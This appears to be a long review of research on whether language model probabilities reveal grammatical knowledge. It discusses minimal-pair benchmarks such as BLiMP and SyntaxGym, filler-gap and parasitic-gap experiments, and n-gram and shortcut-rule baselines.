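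They are right that low probability can't diagnose an ungrammatical sentence. But in a minimal-pair test, the researcher already knows which sentence is ungrammatical and wants to find out whether the model's probabilities respond to the difference. They don't always do so. GPT-2, for example, preferred the grammatical sentence only 55% of the time on one of BLiMP's paradigms. The analogy does show, however, that a model that responds to ungrammatical sentences might be responding to something that usually accompanies ungrammaticality.

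### Do all messages have the same error rate?

The derivation uses one ε for all messages, which Hu and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. They say a message whose correct expression has three levels of centre-embedding is probably more prone to errors than most. Formally, they assume that the error rate varies little with message probability, compared with how much message probability itself varies.

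The probability that a language model gives to breaking the same agreement rule can differ a lot between similar sentences. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) tested language models on sentences that begin like "The slogan on the poster was" and "The slogan on the posters was", and on versions with "were". After the singular subject "slogan", the surprisal of the ungrammatical "were" was 2.4 bits lower when the noun in between was "posters" rather than "poster", which makes "were" about five times more probable. With a plural subject, the effect of a mismatching noun was much smaller.

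A factor of five is small compared with the differences between messages, which easily reach factors of millions, so the formal assumption is still reasonable. The message's probability also cancels within each pair even if error rates differ between pairs. The margin for a pair is then log (K/ε) with that pair's own ε, and it is positive as long as speakers produce the correct string more often than the particular error.

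For some messages, the ungrammatical version may be more probable than the grammatical one. People tend to accept "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John", which is missing a verb. If speakers who attempt such sentences leave out the verb more often than they include it, an accurate model of the corpus should assign a higher probability to the ungrammatical version.

Unequal error rates matter more when researchers compare the size of margins across different kinds of sentences. Suppose the margin is 6.9 with common words and 4.6 with rare ones. The rarity of the words can't have lowered the margin through P(m), because P(m) cancels. According to the formula, the error must be ten times more probable in the sentences with rare words. Either people make more errors with such words or the model is less certain how to use them.

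Some evidence suggests that uncertainty can play a part. *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans* (2018) trained recurrent networks on about 1.27 million sentence openings from Wikipedia to predict whether the coming verb would be singular or plural. The networks made unusually many errors on five test items, which the paper traced to low-frequency words whose grammatical number the networks had apparently not learned well enough. The paper excluded these items from its analysis, but they would be among the most interesting in a study of frequency.

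### A rare error or a broken rule?

Once the message cancels out, the margin measures how improbable the error is. A model that had learned only how rarely each error occurs would therefore have the same margins as a model that had learned a rule. This follows from Hu and colleagues' formula, although they do not draw the conclusion themselves. The variable g is part of a description of how people produce text, and a model can match the resulting probabilities without containing anything that corresponds to g.

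Suppose two models are trained on a text in which "dogs bark" occurs 10,000 times and "dogs barks" ten times. One learns a general rule that plural subjects take plural verbs, with an exception in about one of every thousand sentences. The other doesn't represent grammatical number and stores only how often each verb form follows each noun. Both prefer "dogs bark" by a log-probability margin of 6.9. If "yaks grunt" and "yaks grunts" never occur in the text, the second model has no basis for preferring either, while the first still prefers "yaks grunt" by 6.9, provided it has learned that "yaks" is plural.

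Leivada and colleagues similarly suggested that models may find well-formed sentences less surprising only because such sentences are more common in the training data. Li and Kim (2026) describe the difficulty more generally in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*. Ungrammatical sentences are also unlikely, and models learn from text in which the two properties go together, so it is unclear which of them a difference in probability reflects. Controlling for the message doesn't remove this difficulty, because it doesn't control for the rarity of the error.

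A model that only stored pairs of words would be easy to detect because it would fail on pairs it had not seen. A model that also tracked categories would be harder to distinguish from one that had learned the agreement rule. It would have learned that plural nouns are rarely followed by verbs like "barks", so it would handle unseen combinations equally well. The two models would differ only in whether they treat "dogs barks" as wrong or as very uncommon.

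The margin between two sentences can't show whether a model treats the less probable one as ungrammatical or only as uncommon, because grammatical sentences can also be uncommon ways of saying something. "Never have I seen a yak" is much less common than "I have never seen a yak", but both are grammatical. Hu and colleagues' framework handles this case by assigning the two sentences different messages, but that decision relies on a linguist's knowledge that both are grammatical, which can't be inferred from the two probabilities. How much this matters depends on the theory of grammar. If grammars themselves contain probabilities, a model that treats an error as extremely improbable may have learned most of what there is to learn, but if grammatical rules are categorical, it may have missed the rule altogether.

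We would expect a model's agreement errors to vary from one structure to another if it relied on heuristics, but also if it applied a general rule imperfectly. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) raises the possibility that models with such uneven errors rely on specific patterns or surface heuristics instead of a general rule. However, people's agreement errors vary in much the same way, and few linguists would conclude that people lack the rule.

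The results from the networks trained on Wikipedia suggest that models can make such errors without copying them from people. The researchers had removed every sentence in which subject and verb disagreed. The networks still made errors when a noun of the other number came between subject and verb, most often after a singular subject, as people do. These errors must have come from how the networks processed the sentences. But the networks were trained only to choose between singular and plural, which made number relevant from the start, whereas a language model has to learn from the text that number matters.

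## Is a fall in probability specific to ungrammatical sentences?

A sentence can be improbable because it contains a grammatical error or because it expresses a strange idea. If both lower the probability by similar amounts, we can't tell the cause from the size of the drop. Leivada and colleagues tested whether the drops differ by giving models several kinds of odd sentence.

### Cold beer, cold tears and water cold

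Leivada and colleagues wrote 50 base sentences, such as "John was craving a glass of cold water", and paired each one with four variants. One variant ended in a less frequent phrase, and another reversed the last two words, which made it ungrammatical. The other two were grammatical but odd. The variant they called pragmatically odd had John craving a glass of cold tears, which is peculiar, though tears can be drunk. The one they called semantically odd had him craving a glass of cold laptops, which makes no sense.

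They reasoned that if probability is a good stand-in for grammaticality, the ungrammatical variant should show the largest rise in surprisal over the base sentence. They tested eight models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

| Variant | Ending | Predicted rise in surprisal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less frequent | cold beer | Smallest | Smallest in all eight models |
| Pragmatically odd | cold tears | Second smallest | Similar to the ungrammatical variant in seven models, larger in one |
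| Semantically odd | cold laptops | Second largest | Largest in all eight models |
| Ungrammatical | water cold | Largest | Smaller than for the semantically odd variant in all eight models |

The models did respond to the reversed words. In every model, each of the three odd or ungrammatical variants raised surprisal by at least 7.8 bits more than the less frequent phrase did (one bit is a factor of two in probability). But the semantically odd variant raised surprisal by 2.3 to 4.7 bits more than the ungrammatical one did, so it was roughly 5 to 27 times less probable. The values for individual sentences also overlapped a great deal. Leivada and colleagues conclude that ungrammaticality does not produce a distinctive pattern of surprisal, and that a model's knowledge of syntax cannot be determined from differences in probability alone.

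The less frequent phrases had no significant effect in any model, but this is weak evidence that frequency doesn't matter, because "beer" and "yacht" are not rare words.

A more serious limitation is that the study used only one kind of ungrammatical sentence. Leivada and colleagues point out that adjectives follow nouns in Spanish and other languages, which were probably also in the models' training data. English sometimes allows this order too. "A glass of water cold" could continue with "enough to hurt his teeth", so the error isn't certain until the full stop.

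The ungrammatical sentences did stand out when the error was of a different kind. *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) gave models 70 phrases such as "chilling a drink using", each with a probable ending ("ice"), an improbable one ("snow"), an impossible one ("fire"), an inconceivable one ("yesterday") and an ungrammatical one ("onto"). Average surprisal rose in that order in three versions of GPT-2 and two of Llama 3. The frequency of the endings can't explain this, because the inconceivable and ungrammatical ones were more common in a large corpus than the others.

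So the size of the drop depends heavily on which rule the sentence breaks. Anyone can tell what "a glass of water cold" means, but "chilling a drink using onto" is hard to interpret. Linguists also disagree about whether an ending like "yesterday" breaks a rule of syntax or only one of meaning, and the same doubt applies to the cold laptops. If they break a rule of syntax, the semantically odd variants are ungrammatical too.

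### A different message

A defender of minimal pairs can reply that most of these pairs aren't minimal pairs in the sense of Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, because "cold water" and "cold laptops" express different messages. On their message-and-error account, the gap between two grammatical sentences is simply the gap between their messages:

log P(s₁) − log P(s₂) ≈ log P(m₁) − log P(m₂)

A grammatical sentence and a failed attempt at the same sentence differ in log probability by log (K/ε). The account doesn't require this gap to be larger than the gap between two grammatical sentences with different messages. With the invented numbers used earlier, an error lowers log probability by 6.9, while moving from "He drank the milk" to the rarer message "He milked the yak" lowers it by 9.2. A message about drinking laptops could easily be rarer still.

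This reply works as a defence, because the account never implied that ungrammatical sentences would show the largest drop. But the result doesn't support the account, which sets no values for the probabilities of messages or errors and so would have fitted the opposite order just as well. Accepting the reply also means accepting that an unusual message alone can cause a large drop, which was Leivada and colleagues' main point.

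### Impossible events have no signature either

*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt that nonsense produces a distinctive drop in probability that researchers could subtract. The study compared grammatical sentences about unlikely events with grammatical sentences about impossible ones. For example, it is unlikely that an explorer would give a car a parking ticket, but impossible for a brake to do so.

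They tested up to 35 base models, which are trained only to predict text, on 154 English pairs and 57 Mandarin ones. The models usually did well when the possible event was also typical, such as a doctor discovering a cure. They did worst when the possible event was unusual and the impossible one involved a word related to the topic. For example, one pair was "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer" and the same sentence with "brake", which is more closely related to cars. In that comparison, every model scored at or below chance, so it gave the impossible sentence a higher probability in at least half of the pairs.

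Michaelov and colleagues followed ten Pythia models of different sizes through training. Scores on the other comparisons generally improved, but on this one they never rose above chance, even in the larger models. The Pythia models are small by current standards, so the result may not hold for today's largest models.

The models were also right more often when the word for the possible event was common, and less often when the word for the impossible event was common. This is a reason to be careful with grammatical tests that use different words in the two sentences. BLiMP's "Rose wasn't disturbing Mark" and "Rose wasn't boasting Mark" differ in their verbs, so the margin may reflect how common each verb is and how well it fits the other words, as well as which verb can take an object.

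### Detecting errors and testing models

As in the PTSD analogy, detecting an ungrammatical sentence is different from testing a model on a pair that linguists have already labelled. Detection requires a drop in probability that is specific to ungrammatical sentences. Leivada and colleagues' results show that the drop isn't specific, at least for the error they tried.

To test a model, the drop only has to be sensitive, meaning that it occurs when there is an error. Mentioning tears or laptops would also lower the probability, but that doesn't matter as long as neither sentence in the pair mentions them. Leivada and colleagues' own data show this sensitivity, since the models strongly preferred "cold water" to "water cold" on average.

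Their experiment therefore does not directly address the standard use of BLiMP. But they go beyond the question of detection and argue that the models merely assign low probability to patterns absent from their training data, which is not evidence of syntactic rules. They may be right, but the comparison with tears and laptops can't show this, because a model that had learned the rule for English adjectives could still assign a lower probability to laptops in a glass than to a misplaced adjective.

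A test with labelled sentences can still go wrong if the sentences differ in more than grammaticality. Shammur Chowdhury and Roberto Zamparelli found in 2018 that a recurrent network gave questions like "What did you see the lion that caught?", which break an island constraint, less probability than statements like "You saw the lion that caught the gazelle". This did not by itself show knowledge of islands, because the network also gave grammatical questions like "Did you see the lion that caught the gazelle?" less probability than the statements, though more than the island violations. Chowdhury and Zamparelli concluded that the network was responding to growing complexity and had not learned a general rule.

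Ethan Wilcox, Richard Futrell and Roger Levy object in *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability* (2022) that this conclusion was hasty, because the network might have learned the island constraint and separately underestimated the probability of yes-or-no questions. Their objection is fair, but it also means the original comparison between questions and statements couldn't show that the network had learned the constraint. They recommend measuring the effect of one grammatical change at one point in the sentence.

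### Katzir's charge

In *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, Roni Katzir (2023) doubts that language models have any notion of grammaticality to test. Katzir argues that people can tell "unlikely" from "ungrammatical", but that the distinction is "entirely foreign" to language models. On this view, all of a model's judgements are based on likelihood, so it will generally assign a higher probability to a fairly likely error than to a grammatical but unlikely continuation.

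Katzir's example comes from a conversation with ChatGPT, running GPT-4, in April 2023. He gave it the opening "The little duck that met the horses with the blue spots yesterday" and asked whether "are" or "destroys" was the better next word. It chose "are", although the subject, "duck", is singular, and the reason it gave was that "destroys" would introduce a sudden violent action.

The example is weak evidence for such a general claim. The two words differ in meaning and frequency as well as number, and a little duck is an odd subject for "destroys". A choice between "is" and "are" would have tested agreement much better. ChatGPT was also asked for the "better" word, which may not mean the grammatical one. Katzir presents the exchange only as an illustration and accepts that future models may do better on such examples.

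A fall in probability is not specific to ungrammatical sentences, because string probability measures only how likely a string is. A model could still have separate information about grammaticality, but researchers have to examine its internal activations to find out.

Katzir's other example was more demanding. He asked ChatGPT to choose between two sentences about the arrival of a person "that Mary met yesterday". The first continued "and that John will talk to Ed about tomorrow", while in the second John will talk to Ed "about his new idea". Only the first is grammatical, because in the second the person Mary met has no role in the clause about John. ChatGPT preferred the second and called it clearer and more informative. This sort of sentence became the subject of a larger dispute.

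### Sentences with several linked gaps

In "I know who you talked with yesterday", linguists call "who" a filler and the empty place after "with" a gap. Normally neither can appear without the other, so "I know who you talked with Mary yesterday" and "I know that you talked with yesterday" are both ungrammatical. Wilcox, Futrell and Levy found that neural models had learned this pattern and many of the island constraints, which limit where gaps can appear.

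They took this as evidence against the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, which is that children learn things about their language that the sentences they hear don't provide enough evidence for, so some of that knowledge must be innate. If a general-purpose network can learn island constraints from text, the text contains enough evidence to learn them.

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, replied with harder cases, in which one filler belongs to two gaps (marked here with lines):

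- **Parasitic gap:** "I know who John's talking to ___ is going to annoy ___ soon" is grammatical, but "I know who John's talking to ___ is going to annoy you soon" is not.
- **Across-the-board movement:** "I know who John met ___ recently and is going to annoy ___ soon" is grammatical, but "I know who John met ___ recently and is going to annoy you soon" is not.

In both cases, the first gap is where gaps are normally forbidden, and the second gap makes it acceptable. A model that has learned only that "who" needs a gap somewhere has no basis for rejecting the ungrammatical versions, since they contain one. The sentences are therefore a good test of structure, but they are also rare.

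Lan and colleagues generated 8,064 sets of sentences for parasitic gaps and 6,624 for across-the-board movement. They tested seven models: two trained on speech to children, two trained on Wikipedia, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-J. A model passed a set if it gave "soon" a higher probability than "you" after the same opening words. GPT-3 did best, passing 40.9% of the sets for parasitic gaps and 71.6% for across-the-board movement. No other model passed more than 18.1% for parasitic gaps or 30.1% for across-the-board movement.

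Scores that far below 50% suggest that something was pushing the models towards the wrong answer. Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock (2025), in *Exploring Gaps in the APS*, show what it was likely to be, using GPT-2's surprisal, in bits, for one of the original sets:

| Opening | "you" | "soon" | "you" minus "soon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| I know who Bob's talking to is about to bother … | 4.14 | 22.98 | −18.84 |
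| I know that Bob's talking to Jennifer is about to bother … | 5.77 | 23.34 | −17.57 |

After "who", the ungrammatical "you" is nearly half a million times more probable than the grammatical "soon". But the gap is almost as large after "that", where "you" is correct, so most of the gap is unrelated to the filler. "You" is a very common word and nearly always a plausible object for "bother".

Lan and colleagues had anticipated this problem and used a second measure, difference-in-differences. A model passes if its preference for "soon" over "you" is stronger after "who" than after "that", even if it prefers "you" both times. Scores rose for every model except one, but only GPT-3 and GPT-J did convincingly well. GPT-2 scored 69% on parasitic gaps and fails on the set in the table even by this measure, because −18.84 is lower than −17.57.

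The small models might have failed because they were poor learners or because their training text contained too little evidence. To test this, Lan and colleagues added a couple of hundred generated examples, simpler in structure than the test sentences, to the Wikipedia text and trained one of the networks again. Its score on the second measure rose from 14.4% to 65.5% for parasitic gaps and from 56.7% to 97.2% for across-the-board movement. The network could evidently learn much about these patterns from clear examples. The result comes from a single training run, and Lan and colleagues call their support for the poverty of the stimulus tentative.

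### Comparing the same word in two contexts

Wilcox, Futrell and Levy's paper predates this criticism, but its method avoids comparing "you" with "soon". They measure the same word in each pair of sentences and change the filler, so the word's frequency cancels out. If a model has learned that gaps need fillers, "yesterday" should be less surprising in "I know what the lion devoured yesterday" than in "I know that the lion devoured yesterday". If it has learned that fillers need gaps, "the gazelle" should be more surprising after "what the lion devoured" than after "that the lion devoured".

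Results on subject-verb agreement can depend on which probabilities are compared. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, report GPT-2's results on sentences about keys and cabinets. When they compared "is" with "are" after a singular subject, the correct verb was more probable in 79% of cases. When they compared the same verb after singular and plural subjects, "is" was more probable after the singular subject in every case, and "are" was more probable after the plural subject in 95% of cases. The model and sentences were the same, so part of the apparent failure in the first comparison came from GPT-2's general preference for "are" over "is" in these sentences.

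Even more optimistic researchers have found weaknesses on parasitic gaps. *Learning Syntactic Structures from String Input*, by Wilcox, Gauthier, Levy and colleagues, reports that GPT-2 learned many subtle generalisations but did worse than people on sentences like "I know what you burned after reading yesterday".

Pistotti and colleagues applied the same-word method to 33 new sets of sentences and reached a more favourable conclusion. One set is based on "The investigators know who the story about is likely to damage severely", which has gaps after "about" and "damage". They filled either gap, both or neither, and measured how much replacing "that" with "who" changed GPT-2's surprisal. They took this measurement at the object of "damage" or, if there was no object, at the words after the gap.

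| After "about" | After "damage" | Change in surprisal with "who" |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | Gap | −2.6 bits |
| "the politician" | Gap | −3.5 bits |
| Gap | "the campaign" | +1.3 bits |
| "the politician" | "the campaign" | +4.2 bits |

All four changes were statistically significant, and Pistotti and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has robust knowledge of the rules for fillers and gaps, even in sentences with parasitic gaps. The table supports a narrower conclusion. Its first two rows show that GPT-2 connects "who" with a missing object of "damage", which it could do without any knowledge of how two gaps are linked.

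The third row is more informative. A speaker who knows the rule will still expect a gap after "damage", because the gap after "about" isn't allowed on its own. GPT-2's probabilities also seem to favor a gap there, but much less strongly than in the fourth row, as if the first gap had partly met the requirement for one. The comparison isn't perfect, because the third row's version with "that" is already ungrammatical before "damage".

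A direct test of the link between the gaps is whether GPT-2 gives a second gap a higher probability than a filled object after "who" and the first gap. On the new sentences it did so only 51.5% of the time, which is no better than guessing. But this test again compares different words, such as "severely" and "the campaign", so word frequency can affect the result. The measure that removes word frequency doesn't isolate the link between the gaps.

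Pistotti and colleagues attribute part of GPT-2's earlier failure to ambiguous sentences. For example, "John's talking to" can be read as "John is talking to", which is not the intended structure. In a companion paper, *Evaluating The Impact of Stimulus Quality in Investigations of LLM Language Performance* (2025), they removed these sentences from the original set, and GPT-2's score on the direct test rose only from 5.6% to 7.0%. It reached 60% on ten newly written sets. Those sets also replaced "you" with names like "Anna", which are much less common, so the change in frequency may explain more of the improvement than the clearer structure.

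These disputes concern models that are now several years old. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4, a later model, did far better on parasitic gaps. Its judgements were nearly perfect in English and mostly matched the expected ones in Norwegian. The result held whether the parasitic gap came before or after the main one, so GPT-4 is less likely to be relying on a simple rule about word order. This is evidence against any claim that language models can't handle such sentences, but it doesn't answer Lan and colleagues' argument about children, because GPT-4 learned from far more language than any child hears.

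## Can word counts and surface shortcuts earn a high score?

GPT-2's 83% on BLiMP is evidence of grammatical knowledge only if a model without grammar would score much lower. Researchers have tried several such models, from counts of word sequences to rules like "choose the sentence without 'ever'". The neural models in these comparisons date from about 2018 to 2022 and are far behind current ones, so their scores are now useful mainly for evaluating the tests.

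### What counts of neighbouring words can settle

Warstadt and colleagues ran BLiMP on a 5-gram model, which estimates each word's probability from the four words before it. In its simplest form, the estimate is a ratio of counts:

P(w₅ | w₁, w₂, w₃, w₄) ≈ count(w₁ w₂ w₃ w₄ w₅) / count(w₁ w₂ w₃ w₄)

The counts came from 3.1 billion tokens of news text. Most five-word sequences never occur even in a corpus of that size, so these models fall back on shorter sequences when a longer one is missing. Nothing in the model corresponds to a subject, a clause or a plural.

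| Phenomenon, with an example of the contrast | 5-gram | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular verb forms (Aaron broke / broken the unicycle) | 79.5% | 91.9% | 97.0% |
| Argument structure (disturbing Mark / boasting Mark) | 71.9% | 81.8% | 90.0% |
| Determiner–noun agreement (that chair / that chairs) | 70.0% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
| Control and raising (there was bound / unable to be a fish) | 68.5% | 81.9% | 83.9% |
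| Binding (Carlos said that Lori helped him / himself) | 64.4% | 80.9% | 87.3% |
| Subject–verb agreement (casseroles disgust / disgusts Kayla) | 60.3% | 86.4% | 90.9% |
| Fillers and gaps (Brett knew what / that many waiters find) | 60.2% | 81.3% | 86.9% |
| Islands (which bikes is John fixing / which is John fixing bikes) | 57.2% | 72.7% | 84.9% |
| Quantifiers (no boy knew fewer than / at most six guys) | 53.5% | 79.0% | 86.6% |
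| Reflexive agreement (girls insulted themselves / herself) | 47.9% | 99.3% | 97.5% |
| Words like "ever" (the truck has clearly / ever tipped over) | 45.5% | 76.8% | 88.1% |
| Ellipsis (one important book and … a few / one book and … a few important) | 36.9% | 89.3% | 85.0% |
| Overall | 61.2% | 83.0% | 88.6% |

These averages cover scores on single paradigms that range from 1% to 100%. The 5-gram model got every pair right in the paradigm that compares "Tara thinks that she sounded like Wayne" with "Tara thinks that herself sounded like Wayne", presumably because "that herself" is so rare. It scored 1% on pairs like "Should Monica ever grin?" and "Monica should ever grin", where people scored 98%. News stories seldom begin a sentence with "should" and a name, which probably explains the failure. Two neural models trained on Wikipedia scored 1% and 2% on the same pairs, so this kind of bias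 isn't limited to n-gram models.

Determiner-noun agreement shows most clearly where word counts succeed and fail. "This book" is common and "these book" is very rare, so a count of two-word sequences is enough to choose between them. On the two BLiMP paradigms where a regular noun directly follows its determiner, the 5-gram model scored 88% and 86%. With an adjective in between, as in "those lucky guys", it scored 52% and 50%. The determiner is still within the model's four-word window, but the corpus may not contain "those lucky guys", in which case the model has to use the count for "lucky guys", which leaves out the determiner. GPT-2's scores fell by at most three points when the adjective was added.

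In subject–verb agreement, a noun between the subject and the verb can match the wrong verb form. The 5-gram model scored between 73% and 88% on the four paradigms without such a noun, but only 22% on pairs like "Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer" and the same sentence with "suffers". When the model reaches the verb, "boys" is outside its window, and "Natalie suffers" is an acceptable sequence. It scored 24% on pairs like "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", where "sketch" is still in the window but the whole sequence is too rare to have useful counts. GPT-2 scored 66% and 80% on these two paradigms, so it can't have been relying only on the nearest noun, though the 66% suggests that the nearest noun still misled it fairly often.

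### The words that differ have their own frequencies

The two sentences in a minimal pair share most of their words, but the words that differ are not equally common. Suppose a model gives "this" four times the probability of "these", whatever noun comes next. If all 1,000 pairs in a test have singular nouns, "this" is always right and the model scores 100%. If half the nouns are plural, it scores 50%. With 800 singular and 200 plural nouns, it scores 80%, which could be mistaken for good but imperfect knowledge of agreement.

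Balancing the set exposes this model, but it can also hide real knowledge. The table adds two invented models with the same preference for "this" that also respond to agreement, one weakly (by 1.0) and one strongly (by 6.0).

| Model | Margin for "this book" over "these book" | Margin for "these books" over "this books" | Score, singular nouns only | Score, balanced set | Sum of margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
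| Frequency only | 1.4 | −1.4 | 100% | 50% | 0 |
| Weak agreement | 2.4 | −0.4 | 100% | 50% | 2.0 |
| Strong agreement | 7.4 | 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 12.0 |

The weak-agreement model's preference for "this" outweighs what it has learned about agreement, so it scores no better on the balanced set than the model that ignores agreement. Adding the two margins cancels that preference and leaves twice the effect of agreement.

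In BLiMP's own results, the 5-gram model behaves much like the frequency-only model. On the pairs with "who" and "that", it scored 83% when "that" was right and 18% when "who" was right. On versions with more words in between, it scored 81% and 20%. Each pair of scores averages about 50%, as one would expect from a model that usually gives "that" the higher probability and takes no account of the gap. Taken alone, the 83% would look like evidence that the model was sensitive to gaps. GPT-2 scored 97% and 55% on the first set of pairs, and its average of 76% is well above the 5-gram model's.

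Some of BLiMP's paradigms have no such counterpart. In two of them, the ungrammatical sentence always contains "ever", while the grammatical one has another adverb, such as "often" or "also". A model that gave "ever" a low probability everywhere would get all of these pairs right. The 5-gram model scored only 47% on each of them, so an unbalanced paradigm doesn't guarantee a high score for a model that tracks frequency, though it does make a high score harder to interpret.

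### Crossing two factors

Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, built a stricter test, now known as SyntaxGym. It has 34 sets of English sentences, usually with 20 to 30 items each. Most items have four versions of one sentence, made by combining two changes. The score depends on surprisal at a chosen word or phrase instead of the probability of the whole sentence. A model passes an item only if several comparisons all come out right, and guessing would succeed about 25% of the time.

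One set uses sentences like "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home". Readers tend to take "kicked" as the main verb and stumble at "found". Adding "who was" before "kicked" prevents the misreading, and so does replacing "kicked" with "forgotten", which can't be a main verb here. If a model has the same expectations, adding "who was" should lower the surprisal of "found" more in the version with "kicked" than in the version with "forgotten". The word "found" is the same in all four versions, so its own frequency can't affect the result.

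Wilcox, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?*, had applied the same idea to question words and gaps. These four sentences come from a follow-up, *What Syntactic Structures block Dependencies in RNN Language Models?* by Wilcox, Levy and Futrell (2019):

- (a) I know that you insulted your aunt yesterday.
- (b) I know who you insulted your aunt yesterday.
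- (c) I know that you insulted yesterday.
- (d) I know who you insulted yesterday.

Only (a) and (d) are grammatical. The score uses the surprisal S of "yesterday", the first word after the gap, because it appears in all four:

score = [S(b) − S(a)] − [S(d) − S(c)]

The table illustrates this with invented surprisal values, in bits. "Yesterday" starts at 8 in the ordinary sentence. "Who" adds 1 because it makes any clause a little less predictable, and a missing object adds 5 because "insulted yesterday" is an unusual sequence. If the model connects the question word with the gap, surprisal also falls by 4 when both are present.

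| Sentence | Ordinary surprisal | "Who" | Missing object | Link between them | Total with the link | Total without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) that, object | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| (b) who, object | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| (c) that, gap | 8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| (d) who, gap | 8 | 1 | 5 | −4 | 10 | 14 |

The model with the link scores (9 − 8) − (10 − 13) = 4, and the model without it scores (9 − 8) − (14 − 13) = 0. The 8 cancels because every sentence contains "yesterday". The 1 cancels because "who" has the same effect with and without an object, and the 5 cancels because the missing object has the same effect after "who" and after "that". Comparing (d) directly with (a) would make the model with the link look bad, because (d) has a surprisal 2 bits higher even though both sentences are equally grammatical.

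The recurrent networks that Wilcox and colleagues tested on simple sentences like these typically scored about 4 bits. In the 2018 experiments, a 5-gram model scored exactly zero. Those items had extra words, such as "my brother said", between the question word and the rest of the clause, which put the question word outside the model's four-word window.

The cancellation works only if the separate effects add up in bits. If "who" raised surprisal by 1 in a normal clause but by less in one that was already odd, the score would be above zero without any link between filler and gap. A single score also may not show which half of the pattern a model has learned. A score of 4 could come entirely from lower surprisal at gaps after "who", even if "who" did not make an ordinary object less expected. Wilcox, Levy and Futrell therefore reported the two differences separately in *Hierarchical Representation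 in Neural Language Models* (2019). SyntaxGym's filler-gap test sets also separate the two differences and require both to go in the right direction. A general tendency for "who" to raise surprisal would meet one requirement but fail the other.

After the cancellation, the effect of the combination remains, and combinations also differ in frequency. Clauses with both a question word and a gap are common in English, while clauses with only one of them are rare. The crossed design can show that a model has learned this pattern across many words, but like a simple margin, it does not show whether the model treats exceptions as forbidden.

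Hu, Gauthier and colleagues found that n-gram models never scored much above chance on SyntaxGym, and that how well a neural model predicted text was a poor guide to its score. One type of network, trained on sentences with their grammatical structure marked, predicted new text worse than an ordinary recurrent network at each of four training corpus sizes, yet it scored higher on SyntaxGym on average. If the scores measured only how well a model had learned the frequencies of words and phrases, the ordinary network should have scored higher.

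### Hand-written rules

The most detailed criticism of BLiMP's design comes from Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*. They were responding to the argument that success on a grammar test is more informative than failure, because if a model with no advantages over a child passes, at least one such learner can acquire the knowledge, while a failure may have many causes. They object that this holds only if a model can't pass without that knowledge.

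The critics think BLiMP's templates allow many other shortcuts. All 1,000 pairs in a paradigm have essentially the same structure, which is often simple. In four of the six paradigms for subject–verb agreement, the subject is right next to the verb. In the other two, a second noun comes between them, but the subject is always the first noun in the sentence, so "agree with the first noun" would work every time. The pairs for reflexives like "herself" have only one earlier noun for the reflexive to agree with. The critics also doubt that using equally implausible sentences in a pair, like "Sam ran around some glaciers", makes the implausibility harmless, because it could interact with the grammatical contrast.

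Researchers tested how far shortcuts could go by writing a simple rule for each paradigm. Some rules look for a particular word, some check the ending of the last word, and a few choose the shorter sentence, but none refers to grammatical structure. Together, the rules scored 84.35% on BLiMP, slightly more than GPT-2. On Zorro, a similar benchmark with a vocabulary suited to models trained on speech to children, they scored 93.97%.

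The 84.35% doesn't show that one shallow strategy could score that well across all 67 paradigms, because the critics could see the answers when they wrote the rules and used a different rule for each paradigm. Where "that" is right and "who" is wrong, their rule is to choose the sentence without a "wh" word. Where "who" is right, it is to choose the sentence with one. Each rule is almost perfect on its own paradigm and would fail almost completely on the other. A language model isn't given the paradigm when it assigns probabilities, so it can't switch between opposite rules unless something in the sentences themselves, such as the gap, distinguishes the two paradigms. Still, because such simple rules can succeed on individual paradigms, a high score on any single one is weak evidence of grammatical knowledge.

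The critics' other baselines had to use one method throughout. They trained two 5-gram models on the same speech to children that was used to train BabyBERTa, a small transformer. One model counted sequences of words, and the other counted sequences of parts of speech, such as "determiner, noun, verb".

| Benchmark | BabyBERTa | 5-gram, words | 5-gram, parts of speech | Either 5-gram right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
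| Zorro | 78.91% | 63.44% | 57.59% | 83.43% |
| BLiMP | 60.72% | 50.72% | 37.93% | 68.32% |

At least one of the two 5-gram models beat BabyBERTa on 11 of Zorro's 23 paradigms and on about a third of BLiMP's, which is a real problem for claims about BabyBERTa. The high values in the last column are weaker evidence, though Vázquez Martínez and colleagues take them as a sign that many paradigms test surface properties. That column counts a pair as correct if either model got it right, so two models guessing independently at random would score 75% on average. The very low 37.93% probably reflects ties, because "himself" and "herself" are the same part of speech, so the model gives both sentences the same probability and gets no credit.

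### Linguists' examples instead of templates

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend a different test, LI-Adger, which they arranged into 2,391 minimal pairs. It consists of the *Linguistic Inquiry* and textbook examples that Sprouse and colleagues had used, and covers 519 types of sentence, with eight hand-written examples of each and ratings from large numbers of speakers. Every model tested fell further short of people on LI-Adger than on BLiMP. A trigram model scored with SLOR did about as well as the BabyBERTa models and came close to RoBERTa, a larger transformer, trained on 10 million words. However, the trigram model had the advantage of being trained on 100 million words.

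They also measured how consistent the scores were. If a judgement depends on structure, the eight examples of one type should get similar scores even though their words differ. On a common scale, people's ratings varied by 0.288 standard deviations within a type, and the neural models' scores varied by 0.451 to 0.554. The trigram model's raw log probabilities varied by only 0.331, which made it the most human-like model on this measure, even though nobody considers it a good model of human judgement. With SLOR, the same model's scores varied the most, at 0.599. The critics sensibly conclude that a good result on one test isn't enough.

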